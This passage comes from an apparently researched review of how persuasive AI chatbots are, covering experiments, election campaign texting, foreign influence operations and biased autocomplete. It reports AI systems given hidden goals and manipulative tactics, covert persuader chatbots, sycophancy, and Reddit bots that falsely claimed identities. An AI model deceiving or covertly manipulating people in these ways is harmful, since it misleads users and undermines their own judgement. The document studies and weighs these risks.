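2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. A model that scores another model's output in this way is called a reward model.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies to each message.
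4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

Burtell and Woodside described this kind of selection in 2023. It doesn't change the persuading model, so people can use it with commercial models they can't retrain. With two open models from Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download and modify, it added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller of the two became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

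Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training a model to imitate persuasive arguments worked better. They first trained a small Llama model on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused requests to be persuasive. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed readers' minds more. They assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of the three resulting versions, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts.

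Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 SD compared with the conspiracy training alone. The final stage added 0.03 SD, which was not significant. These results may differ from the *Science* study's because a model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website has more to gain from good examples than one already trained for ordinary conversation. The two studies also used preferences differently. One trained the model on pairs of finished arguments, while the other picked the best reply at each turn of a live conversation.

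The 2026 result should be treated with caution because GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral texts did, while many other experiments have found that GPT-4-era models can persuade people. Either those texts were weak or the experiment was poor at detecting persuasion.

### Bigger models and personal data

When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in initial training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Developers' choices in post-training can therefore matter more than a large increase in size, even when those choices aren't public.

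Personal data mattered much less. Political microtargeting, or tailoring messages to individuals, became notorious after claims about the role of the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica in the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum. The *Science* team tried several versions. They gave some models the person's initial rating and their explanation for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, party and ideology. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1.

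Some earlier research found larger effects. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT messages tailored to the reader were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. They also cite work by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation appeared to raise the odds of persuasion by 81%. But that figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without that data, so it combines the benefit of the data with the benefit of using GPT-4.

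Argyle and colleagues' experiments help separate an argument's content from its presentation. They found no clear advantage for either tailored messages or conversation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nearly 3,700 American adults in these experiments faced arguments against their own views on immigration or schools. Some read one generic paragraph, and others a version tailored to their demographic details. A third group debated the chatbot for six turns. In the last group, the chatbot used motivational interviewing, a therapist's technique of asking questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

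People's views moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and motivational interviewing was often the least effective approach. The researchers checked the texts and found that the core arguments were the same in every group. If information accounts for most of the persuasion, we would expect roughly this result, because changing only the presentation would make little difference.

It may also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues reached a different conclusion about conversations. In their experiments, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A conversation leaves room for more claims, although the two teams also used different models and issues.

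Argyle's team also measured feelings towards political opponents. People who moderated their policy views mostly showed no more respect for the other side than before. The exception was the conversations about schools, where the chatbot had argued directly for tolerance.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

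| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using a reward model to choose open models' replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling models to use information | +2.3 on average across all models | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Replacing the older GPT-4o with the newer version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

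When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. One likely reason is that a model asked for many facts runs out of those it can state reliably and starts to produce doubtful ones.

To test whether falsehoods were persuasive, the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information. It was no more persuasive than when they told it only to use information, and its estimated effect was slightly smaller. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the wider data, too, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims therefore seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims, though a false claim may still persuade someone just as well as a true one.

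The researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the best model, training, instruction and personal data. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. It would also make about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation in the study.

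### Telling a chatbot to manipulate people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the tactics missing from the *Science* study. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants talked to the model about a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, or a choice between two invented food supplements.

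In each conversation, the model had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards the riskier fund. The researchers told one version to pursue this goal with manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other people, and making the person doubt their own perception or the world around them. Another version had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to the model.

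With the manipulative instruction, 30.3% of the model's replies in the policy conversations contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% for the other version. But the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two versions changed people's policy views. Both changed them more than the cards did.

On other measures, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing preference for a fund and at getting them to switch supplements, but it was no better at getting them to switch funds or stake their own bonus on the investment. The added manipulation was not the main source of the model's influence.

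Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in the direction it was pushing, while those in which it maligned other people or made the person doubt the world around them tended to produce more. We can't tell from this whether guilt puts people off, because the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't correct these results for the number of relationships they tested, so some may be due to chance.

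The comparison is also limited because even the version told not to deceive used some manipulative tactics, so no group talked to a chatbot that used none. The conversations were short, and the chatbot was unfamiliar to participants. Guilt may work differently in a companion app, where the user has an attachment to lose, and the researchers list companionship among the settings that still need study.

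### The Shanghai finding about positive emotion

Another result seems to suggest that the best persuaders leave people feeling good. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which 8,913 people discussed subjects such as nuclear power and self-driving cars with language models. The models posed as helpful assistants while trying to steer people away from their initial opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 63% of conversations and Qwen 2.5, the least successful model, in 41%. These rates include any shift in the intended direction, even one that might have happened anyway.

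The Shanghai researchers used software to score the sentiment of the models' replies, but they didn't measure how the human participants felt. More than 90% of the replies from Claude and DeepSeek sounded positive, whereas up to 22% of the replies from some weaker models sounded negative. From these scores, the researchers reported that more persuasive models were associated with more positive sentiment, while weaker ones drew more neutral or negative emotional reactions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this finding in an update.

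The more persuasive models in this group wrote in a more cheerful tone. They were also more capable in general, so their tone may not explain their success. Still, if hostile or gloomy language were what made AI persuasive, we would expect the opposite pattern.

In the update's own persuasion experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each changed a simulated person's opinion about 99% of the time. The 2025 work suggests that real people are persuaded far less often. In that work, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 94% of conversations with a simulated person on the same nine subjects, compared with 63% with real people.

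### Why people may agree without acting

An argument that changes someone's opinion may not lead them to do anything. Akbulut and colleagues measured both opinions and actions. After a policy conversation, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. After the other conversations, they could ask to speak to an adviser, stake bonus money on their investment, or give up some of it for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups and rewards were fictional, but participants believed they were real.

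Across the three subjects, whether people read the cards or talked to a chatbot significantly affected all six measures of belief, but only two of the six measures of action. People who talked to a chatbot about policy were more likely to sign a petition for the chatbot's side, but no more likely to donate. Those who discussed investments were more likely to stake their bonus, but no more likely to ask for advice.

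Even the petition result may mostly reflect changed opinions. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final view, so only people who ended up on the chatbot's side could sign for that side. Persuading more people would produce more signatures, even if the conversation made none of them more eager to act.

Opinions and actions can differ because they depend on different questions. Evidence that a sugar tax reduces obesity helps show whether the tax is a good idea. Someone deciding whether to give £1 to a campaign for it also has to consider whether the pound will make any difference, whether the campaign is competent, and whether they would rather keep the money. More facts about obesity don't help with those questions. A story about one sick child might make the need feel immediate and prompt a donation without changing anyone's opinion of the tax.

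This would explain why Claude raised donations in the 2026 contest while Gemini's policy conversations didn't. Claude argued for the donation itself, whereas Gemini argued for a policy and the request for money came afterwards. The supplement results fit less well. Buying a supplement follows quite directly from being told it is better, but the conversations didn't increase purchases. This may be because participants found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health.

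In the DeepMind experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less action and less change in belief. None of the evidence above shows that fear or guilt is the best way to make people act.

### Is a flood of partly false claims manipulation?

If manipulation means deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, it is hard to say whether the most persuasive chatbots in the *Science* study were manipulative. They gave reasons, as honest persuaders do, but nearly a third of those reasons were inaccurate.

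The argument for calling this manipulation starts with how little time people have to check the claims. Twenty-two claims in a nine-minute conversation is about one every 25 seconds. A reader could check any one of them but not all, and participants in the 2026 contest barely noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. So people have to judge the case by how well supported it looks, and false claims make it look better supported than it is. If each claim really adds 0.3 points, seven false ones would account for about 2 of the 16 points. This seems close to what Akbulut and colleagues count as manipulation, which includes misrepresenting information to get around someone's informed reasoning.

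But their definition also requires the influence to be deliberate. A friend who argues passionately for a sugar tax and gets some statistics wrong is unreliable, but we wouldn't usually call them manipulative. The chatbots' claims were also in plain view, so people could question them, ask for a source or stop reading, which they couldn't do with a hidden influence. Most of the claims were true, and making many true claims is ordinary advocacy, so the number of claims isn't manipulative in itself.

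The objection about intention is the strongest, but it applies better to the software than to the people who use it. A campaign that didn't know its chatbot was making things up would be careless, but one that had read the accuracy figures and chose the more persuasive instruction anyway would know that it was going to mislead many voters. That is deception by any ordinary standard, even if the campaign never asked for a lie or appealed to fear or anger.

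## Do these effects appear outside experiments?

So far these effects hardly appear outside experiments. The best evidence comes from people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. Some of them had a version that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy. It shifted their views by 0.034 SD, so little that the true effect may be zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people shifted their views by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

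### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first used a covert chatbot that behaved normally until the policy came up, then argued against the user's earlier view without disclosing it. The second, a control group, used the same kind of chatbot without this modification. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, but afterwards had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. On a two-option question, eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

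When a chatbot openly set out to persuade people and they went along with the conversation, their views of the policy shifted by 21 percentage points. That is close to the 20.3 points that Chen and colleagues, a team that included Kalla, found in their survey experiment on university fees. The open conversation is therefore evidence against two explanations for the covert chatbot's small effect, that the model was a poor persuader and that nobody would change their mind about this policy.

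If a covert argument was as powerful as an open conversation, the average effect of 0.034 SD implies that only about 9% of participants encountered one (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If everyone encountered one, it was about a tenth as powerful. The truth is probably in between. Most people don't ask a chatbot about any particular economic policy in a given two months. Those who do may want help with an essay or a tax form, and a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can't answer with twenty facts in favour of the other side. Earlier experiments suggest that the number of claims matters a good deal to persuasion. An opinion that changed in the first week also had seven weeks to change back, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

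Although the study was large, it could not measure such a small effect precisely. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin, while participants dropping out would widen it. By this rough calculation, the true effect of the covert chatbot could be anywhere from zero to about 0.12 SD. That range excludes an effect as large as the open conversation's but includes one a third as large.

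Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a chatbot that waits to be asked. But a company that wanted to push a policy could have its chatbot raise the subject itself, which Kalla's did not do, although users might then notice and leave. The company could also continue for years instead of weeks. If the effect is real, a shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would be a million people.

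### From a text message to a vote

To influence an election or a policy, a chatbot has to reach people, hold their attention long enough to make a case, and change their attitudes. The change then has to last until it matters, and people have to act on it. Some people drop out at each step, so the final effect depends on multiplying the shares who remain. Even a very persuasive chatbot will have very little effect if hardly anyone replies to it.

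Survey experiments mostly measure the middle of this chain. Researchers recruit and pay the participants, so the first two steps are nearly guaranteed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and point out that it leaves aside whether people regard a campaign's use of AI as legitimate. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* noted that the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland did not measure how people voted, so they did not test the last step either.

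Felix Simon, the Oxford researcher who co-wrote *Don't Panic Yet*, thinks AI persuasion will mostly fail at the early steps. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. The experiments support the first half of this argument better than the second. Nearly half of the people who initially opposed a British policy proposal supported it after talking to a chatbot. But in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, chatbots that discussed policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters only 2.3 points towards Trump.

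During the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns began using AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how this works. The campaign supplies speeches, press releases and other approved material, and one vendor, Convos.ai, says its software will discuss nothing else. The software texts a voter, and if a conversation follows, Convos.ai rates the voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100. The campaign uses the score to decide whom to contact again. Each of these steps can be roughly quantified.

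Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS that it had sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or a little over one conversation for every hundred texts. The firm also said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, but it did not say how many stay for six minutes, the typical length of the American election conversations. Suppose that half stay that long.

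The nearest evidence for the next two steps comes from the same election experiments. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, one of the senior researchers, as saying that about one American participant in 25 switched their stated vote, and that a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. The last step is another guess, that 60% of the people concerned turn out and vote the way they said they would.

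| Step | Share who remain | Number left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector sends a text | | 3,000,000 texts | Vector's figure |
| The voter replies and a conversation begins | 1.2% | 35,000 people | Vector's figure |
| The voter stays for about six minutes | 50% | 17,500 | Assumed |
| The voter switches their stated vote | 4% | 700 | Assumed, from the 2024 experiment |
| The switch survives for a month | 33% | about 230 | Assumed, from the 2024 experiment |
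| The voter turns out and votes that way | 60% | about 140 | Assumed |

On these assumptions, 3 million texts change about 140 votes, or one for every 21,000 texts. If all 140 were in one congressional district where 300,000 people voted, they would be about 0.05% of the votes there.

The assumed figures could be far off in either direction. Rand also said that about one person in ten switched in Canada and Poland, and that around half the effect remained after a month in Britain. Those figures would give 1,750 votes if everyone who replied stayed in the conversation and everyone who switched voted that way. But even 4% looks too high for the United States, where each chatbot in the experiment raised its own candidate's share by about 2 percentage points or less. With 2% instead of 4%, and only a tenth of repliers staying long enough, the estimate is 14 votes.

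Chatbots may also be less persuasive by text message. In the 2026 contest, chatbots limited to about 50 words a message did no better than elite debaters, and people don't expect 300-word texts. Vector says it has trained its AI in deep canvassing, but when the *Science* team tried that technique, it was less persuasive than simply telling the AI to persuade. However, someone who talks to a campaign's chatbot for an hour might be persuaded more than a paid participant who talks for six minutes, and no experiment has yet tested this.

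The smaller campaign that CBS followed had a slightly higher reply rate. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had back-and-forth conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%. Under the table's assumptions, that would give him one or two extra votes. But his campaign mainly wanted to hear what voters cared about, and planned to follow up with human callers. Parsi himself phoned everyone who had complained about being contacted by AI, as well as people the software had rated as strongly opposed to him. The estimate leaves out any votes he won by phone or lost by annoying people.

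Doubling either the reply rate or the chatbot's persuasiveness would double the number of votes, but the reply rate has much more room to improve. Just over 1 in 100 texts led to a conversation, so the number of conversations could in principle rise more than eightyfold. A chatbot that already persuades one listener in 25 could become at most 25 times as effective.

Researchers have measured the final step least, but some evidence suggests that AI can get people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight real British petitions and had a leading model try to persuade them to sign it. The conversations had a sizeable effect on signing. As in the DeepMind experiments, the effect on people's actions did not always match the effect on their attitudes. In the contest with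 professional canvassers, a chatbot could also raise donations, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed with their £1 bonuses.

In both cases the chatbot asked for something the person could do immediately, on the same screen. A vote usually comes days or weeks later, after the other side has made its case. Rand also warned that the voting intentions in his own results are not actual votes.

### What a persuaded voter costs

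AI can write a message for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to show it to people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues, 2025) estimates the combined cost for political campaigns. According to Simon, persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

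The logic of such an estimate is a single division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to take in the message ÷ share of those people it persuades

If it cost $2 to get someone into a conversation and one conversation in 25 changed a vote, each persuaded voter would cost $2 ÷ 0.04, or $50. These inputs are invented, but the result is about the lower end of the published range. If each conversation cost $4, a persuaded voter would cost $100 and the chatbot would have no advantage.

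The saving in the 2025 estimate presumably comes from lower delivery costs. The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Participants either talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Across the three issues, the persuasive effects of the chatbot and the video differed by 0.001 percentage points. Since the chatbot was no more persuasive than the video, it could cost less per persuaded voter only if it cost less to deliver.

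In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots using newer models won over about one and a half times as many people as a campaign advertisement did. If that ratio held outside a survey and the cost of reaching people stayed the same, the estimated cost per person persuaded would fall to between $32 and $50. The ratio might not hold, however. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* notes that participants in the 2025 study knew they were talking to an AI for scientific research, which may have made it seem more neutral than it would in a campaign.

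The answer also depends heavily on when a voter counts as persuaded. If each of Vector's texts cost 2 cents, which is only a guess, 3 million of them would cost $60,000. That is about $86 for each of the 700 people in the table who switch their stated vote, which is cheaper than traditional methods, but about $430 for each of the 140 who go on to vote that way. Neither figure includes the firm's fee. A campaign comparing chatbots with door-knocking would need to count voters as persuaded at the same stage for both, since people persuaded by a canvasser can also change their minds again or stay at home.

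Even at the lowest of these prices, AI persuasion is not cheap enough to change what a campaign can afford. At $32 a voter, persuading 100,000 people would cost $3.2 million. Well-funded campaigns could pay that, but older methods could already have persuaded about 32,000 people for the same money.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent heavily on AI in 2026, though mostly on video. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026. By the last weekend before the 3 November vote, the group had found nearly 300 of these advertisements, mostly sponsored by Republicans.

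The Democrats won by a landslide. One of the advertisements appeared to show Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another appeared to show James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. Researchers and campaign strategists thought many of the advertisements failed because they used doctored pictures or showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have made voters feel that someone was trying to manipulate them.

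In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist and blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that the election results are evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work in practice. He puts the Republican share of spending on these advertisements at about 90%. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

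This is a reasonable argument against the idea that AI advertising strongly influenced voters, but it applies much less to chatbots. A fake video of a man with a crayon makes one claim and gives viewers good reason to distrust it. It can't answer objections or offer many plausible facts, as a chatbot can in a conversation. The software saved the campaigns the cost of actors and a film crew, but people presumably still decided what the advertisements should say.

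Losing an election also doesn't show that an advertisement had no effect. Without the advertisement, the Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if it had put people off.

### Why a one-point effect would stay hidden

An election result can't show whether AI messages changed it, even if their effect was large enough to matter. Suppose that AI messages persuaded one voter in every hundred in a state to switch from the Democrats to the Republicans, and the Democrats won by 52% to 48%. Without the messages, they would have won by 53% to 47%. The messages cut the lead by two points, which is enough to decide many close elections. But people see only the final result, and a good debate, a bad jobs report or rain could equally have produced it.

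Polls don't provide the missing comparison. They were off by about four points in the races Tadepalli mentions, and polls can be off by that much because supporters of one party are less willing to answer the phone. An error of that size would hide a two-point change in the lead. If the messages had been running for weeks, the polls would also reflect some of their effect.

Comparing states with many AI messages to states with few doesn't solve the problem either, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race or are in trouble. If a party did badly in the places with the most AI advertising, the advertising might have backfired, or the party might have bought it there because it was already losing. And if both parties use equally good chatbots, each could change thousands of votes while the totals stay the same.

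A campaign could find out by leaving a random group of voters alone. It would have to ask both groups how they voted, because American voter records show who turned out but not whom they chose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, it would need answers from about 39,000 people in each group, while Kalla's whole experiment had 3,160. For the same reason, Kalla and Broockman had to pool 40 field experiments to reach their estimate of zero effect from ordinary campaigning.

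The effects in the worked example are far below even this threshold. No poll or election result could show whether Vector's texts changed 140 votes or none. The 2026 results rule out a dramatic effect, such as AI advertising producing a ten-point win for the side that bought most of it, but they can't distinguish a one-point effect from zero.

### Foreign campaigns that few people read

Foreign governments also tried to influence the midterms, and AI made it easy for them to produce material. According to CNA, American intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others but judged them minimal overall. Activity did not surge around election day as officials had expected.

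Investigators found a great deal of text with few real readers. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, looked at three groups of accounts linked to China and found that they got most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, published more than 150,000 posts on X in support of aims in the United States, Israel and France. It had more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 automated ones to promote them. An operation linked to Iran published about 100 articles under the names of invented writers. The articles were mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the election.

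The same thing happened in earlier years. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models. The report described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These operations fail at the first step of the chain, since hardly anyone sees their material, so better writing would not help much. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations never get past this barrier, but can have a greater impact if an influencer or politician shares their material with an existing audience.

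The covert campaigns that investigators have caught are a poor guide to the rest. They are probably less skilful than average, because a clumsy operation with a thousand bots is easier to find than a careful one with a dozen believable accounts. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, gave CNA several reasons for caution. Officials may have stopped some attempts quietly, others may come to light much later, and targets have an incentive to keep quiet. Messages in private chat groups are also much harder for outsiders to track.

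Ahmed also thinks votes may be the wrong thing to measure. When fakes are common, people can dismiss real evidence as fake, and he believes a slow loss of trust in institutions is the bigger danger. Trust could decline this way even if no fake ever changed a vote, but the effect would be very hard to measure because trust can fall for many other reasons.

### Covert AI accounts on Reddit

One group of covert accounts did get replies from real people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The other users didn't know that AI ran the accounts and had not agreed to take part in a study.

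Software first guessed some users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A language model then drafted 16 possible replies, another chose the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment was over. The moderators made it public in April 2025, and Reddit banned the accounts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' paper was taken down, so there is no published measure of how persuasive the accounts were.

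The moderators did release the comments, and in *How Far Did They Go?* Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them. (Ahmed is the researcher CNA interviewed about the midterms.) Nearly all the comments contained some appeal to authority, and three-quarters referred to an outside source such as a law or a research report. About two-thirds either mentioned some aspect of the other person's identity or claimed an identity for the writer. About a fifth contained something the analysts thought would encourage readers to judge by their feelings. The comments had more appeals to authority, more disagreement and more citations of outside sources than human arguments on the same forum.

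In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as a profession or a history of trauma. A language model wrote the comments, so these claims were false and misled readers about who was talking to them. This is manipulation under almost any definition, even where the argument that followed was sound. Readers could look up a cited law, but they couldn't check a stranger's experiences.

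It is harder to tell whether the AI comments changed people's views. Users of the forum award a delta to a comment that they say changed their view, and publicly reported totals for the AI accounts range from 6 to 12 each. But human commenters also earn deltas, and the researchers had no control group whose opinions they measured before and after. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments and don't claim to have measured persuasion.

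The forum was also an unusually easy place to find an audience, because people go there to hear opposing arguments and often reply to them. A covert account posting the same comments under a news story would have had to compete for attention with everything else on the page.

### How much does the lack of visible influence prove?

Tadepalli's explanation is that the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, the chatbot can write long and coherent paragraphs, and people treat it as a trustworthy source by default. People who sign up may also hold their opinions rather loosely. Outside a study, a canvasser has little time to get someone's attention.

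He supports this with figures from the text campaigns, but wrongly combines two of them. He writes that 1.7% of one campaign's voters responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. CBS News reported the 1.7% for Parsi's campaign and the 10% to 20% for Vector, which had a lower response rate. His broader point still holds, because both response rates are very low.

His best argument is that campaigns and intelligence agencies have hardly used persuasive language models, even though all of them have access to one and much to gain. If these models could win elections, someone should have used them on a large scale by now, and rivals should have done the same. The models are therefore probably less useful than they look in the laboratory.

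The main reply is that campaigns have had little time to adopt these systems. The models that beat elite debaters date from late 2025 and 2026, and campaigns usually take more than one election to adopt a new method. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". Vector's 35,000 conversations are a lot for one firm but few compared with the tens of millions of people who vote in a midterm election.

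With so few conversations, the election would have looked the same whether chatbots were as persuasive as the experiments suggest or not persuasive at all, so the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence about how persuasive they are. It is better evidence about how hard it is to get voters to talk to them, which is mostly what Simon and Tadepalli argue. Their views about 2026 are consistent with every result from the experiments.

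Kalla's experiment, which appeared nine days after Tadepalli's essay, is much stronger evidence for the sceptics than anything from the midterms. It had a control group, lasted eight weeks, and studied people who were already using the chatbot. It also weakens one of Tadepalli's explanations. Similar people moved by 21 percentage points in one open conversation, so the participants whose opinions barely moved over two months of covert argument could have been persuaded if they had had a reason to spend several minutes on the subject.

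Some people already go to AI with questions about elections, so no campaign has to text them or keep them interested. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections, depending on how the question was asked. Another survey found that 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI-written summaries in search engines. The Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. In preliminary results, ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, although what its answers emphasised leaned slightly towards the user's own party.

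## Do chatbots shift opinions when nobody has told them to?

Chatbots can shift people's opinions without being asked to, though an ordinary answer seems to have only a small effect. This can happen in three main ways. A model can pick up a slant in training and, for example, describe striking workers' grievances at length but only briefly mention the strike's harm to everyone else. A writing assistant can suggest the next words of a sentence, and the writer may come to believe what they write with its help. A chatbot can also agree too readily with its users, which researchers call sycophancy, and leave them more certain of what they already thought.

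Slanted answers and suggestions push everyone who sees them in the same direction. Sycophancy pushes people further in whichever direction they already lean, so it could divide a population without changing its average opinion.

### Slanted summaries of history

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two other groups read versions that the researchers had deliberately given a liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

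Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). People averaged 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the ordinary GPT-4o summaries, a difference of 0.14 SD, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The deliberately liberal summaries had twice the effect, at 0.28 SD, and the conservative ones moved people 0.13 SD in the conservative direction.

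The evidence for the ordinary summaries' effect is fairly weak. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no clear effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. Such a small effect could easily go undetected in smaller groups, but the original result could also have been due to chance. Wikipedia has its own framing too, so the experiment compares two sources and doesn't measure how far either is from neutral.

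The slant itself seems to extend beyond these two events. GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of similar episodes, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. Fact-checking these summaries wouldn't reveal the slant, because it lies in what they emphasise.

### Suggestions that appear as people write

A slant may have more influence when it reaches people as they write. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) describe two experiments with 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *Science Advances* published the experiments in 2026. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant set to favour one side suggested how to continue.

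UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. People's views moved towards the assistant's whichever way it leaned. A news digest, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If that second-hand figure is right, the shift equals about 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as much as an openly persuasive chatbot shifted opinions in a whole conversation.

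Most participants didn't notice the bias. Neither warning people beforehand that the assistant would be biased nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. A warning about bias did make ChatGPT less persuasive in the experiment where it openly argued with people about economics. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a phrase that fits into their own essay.

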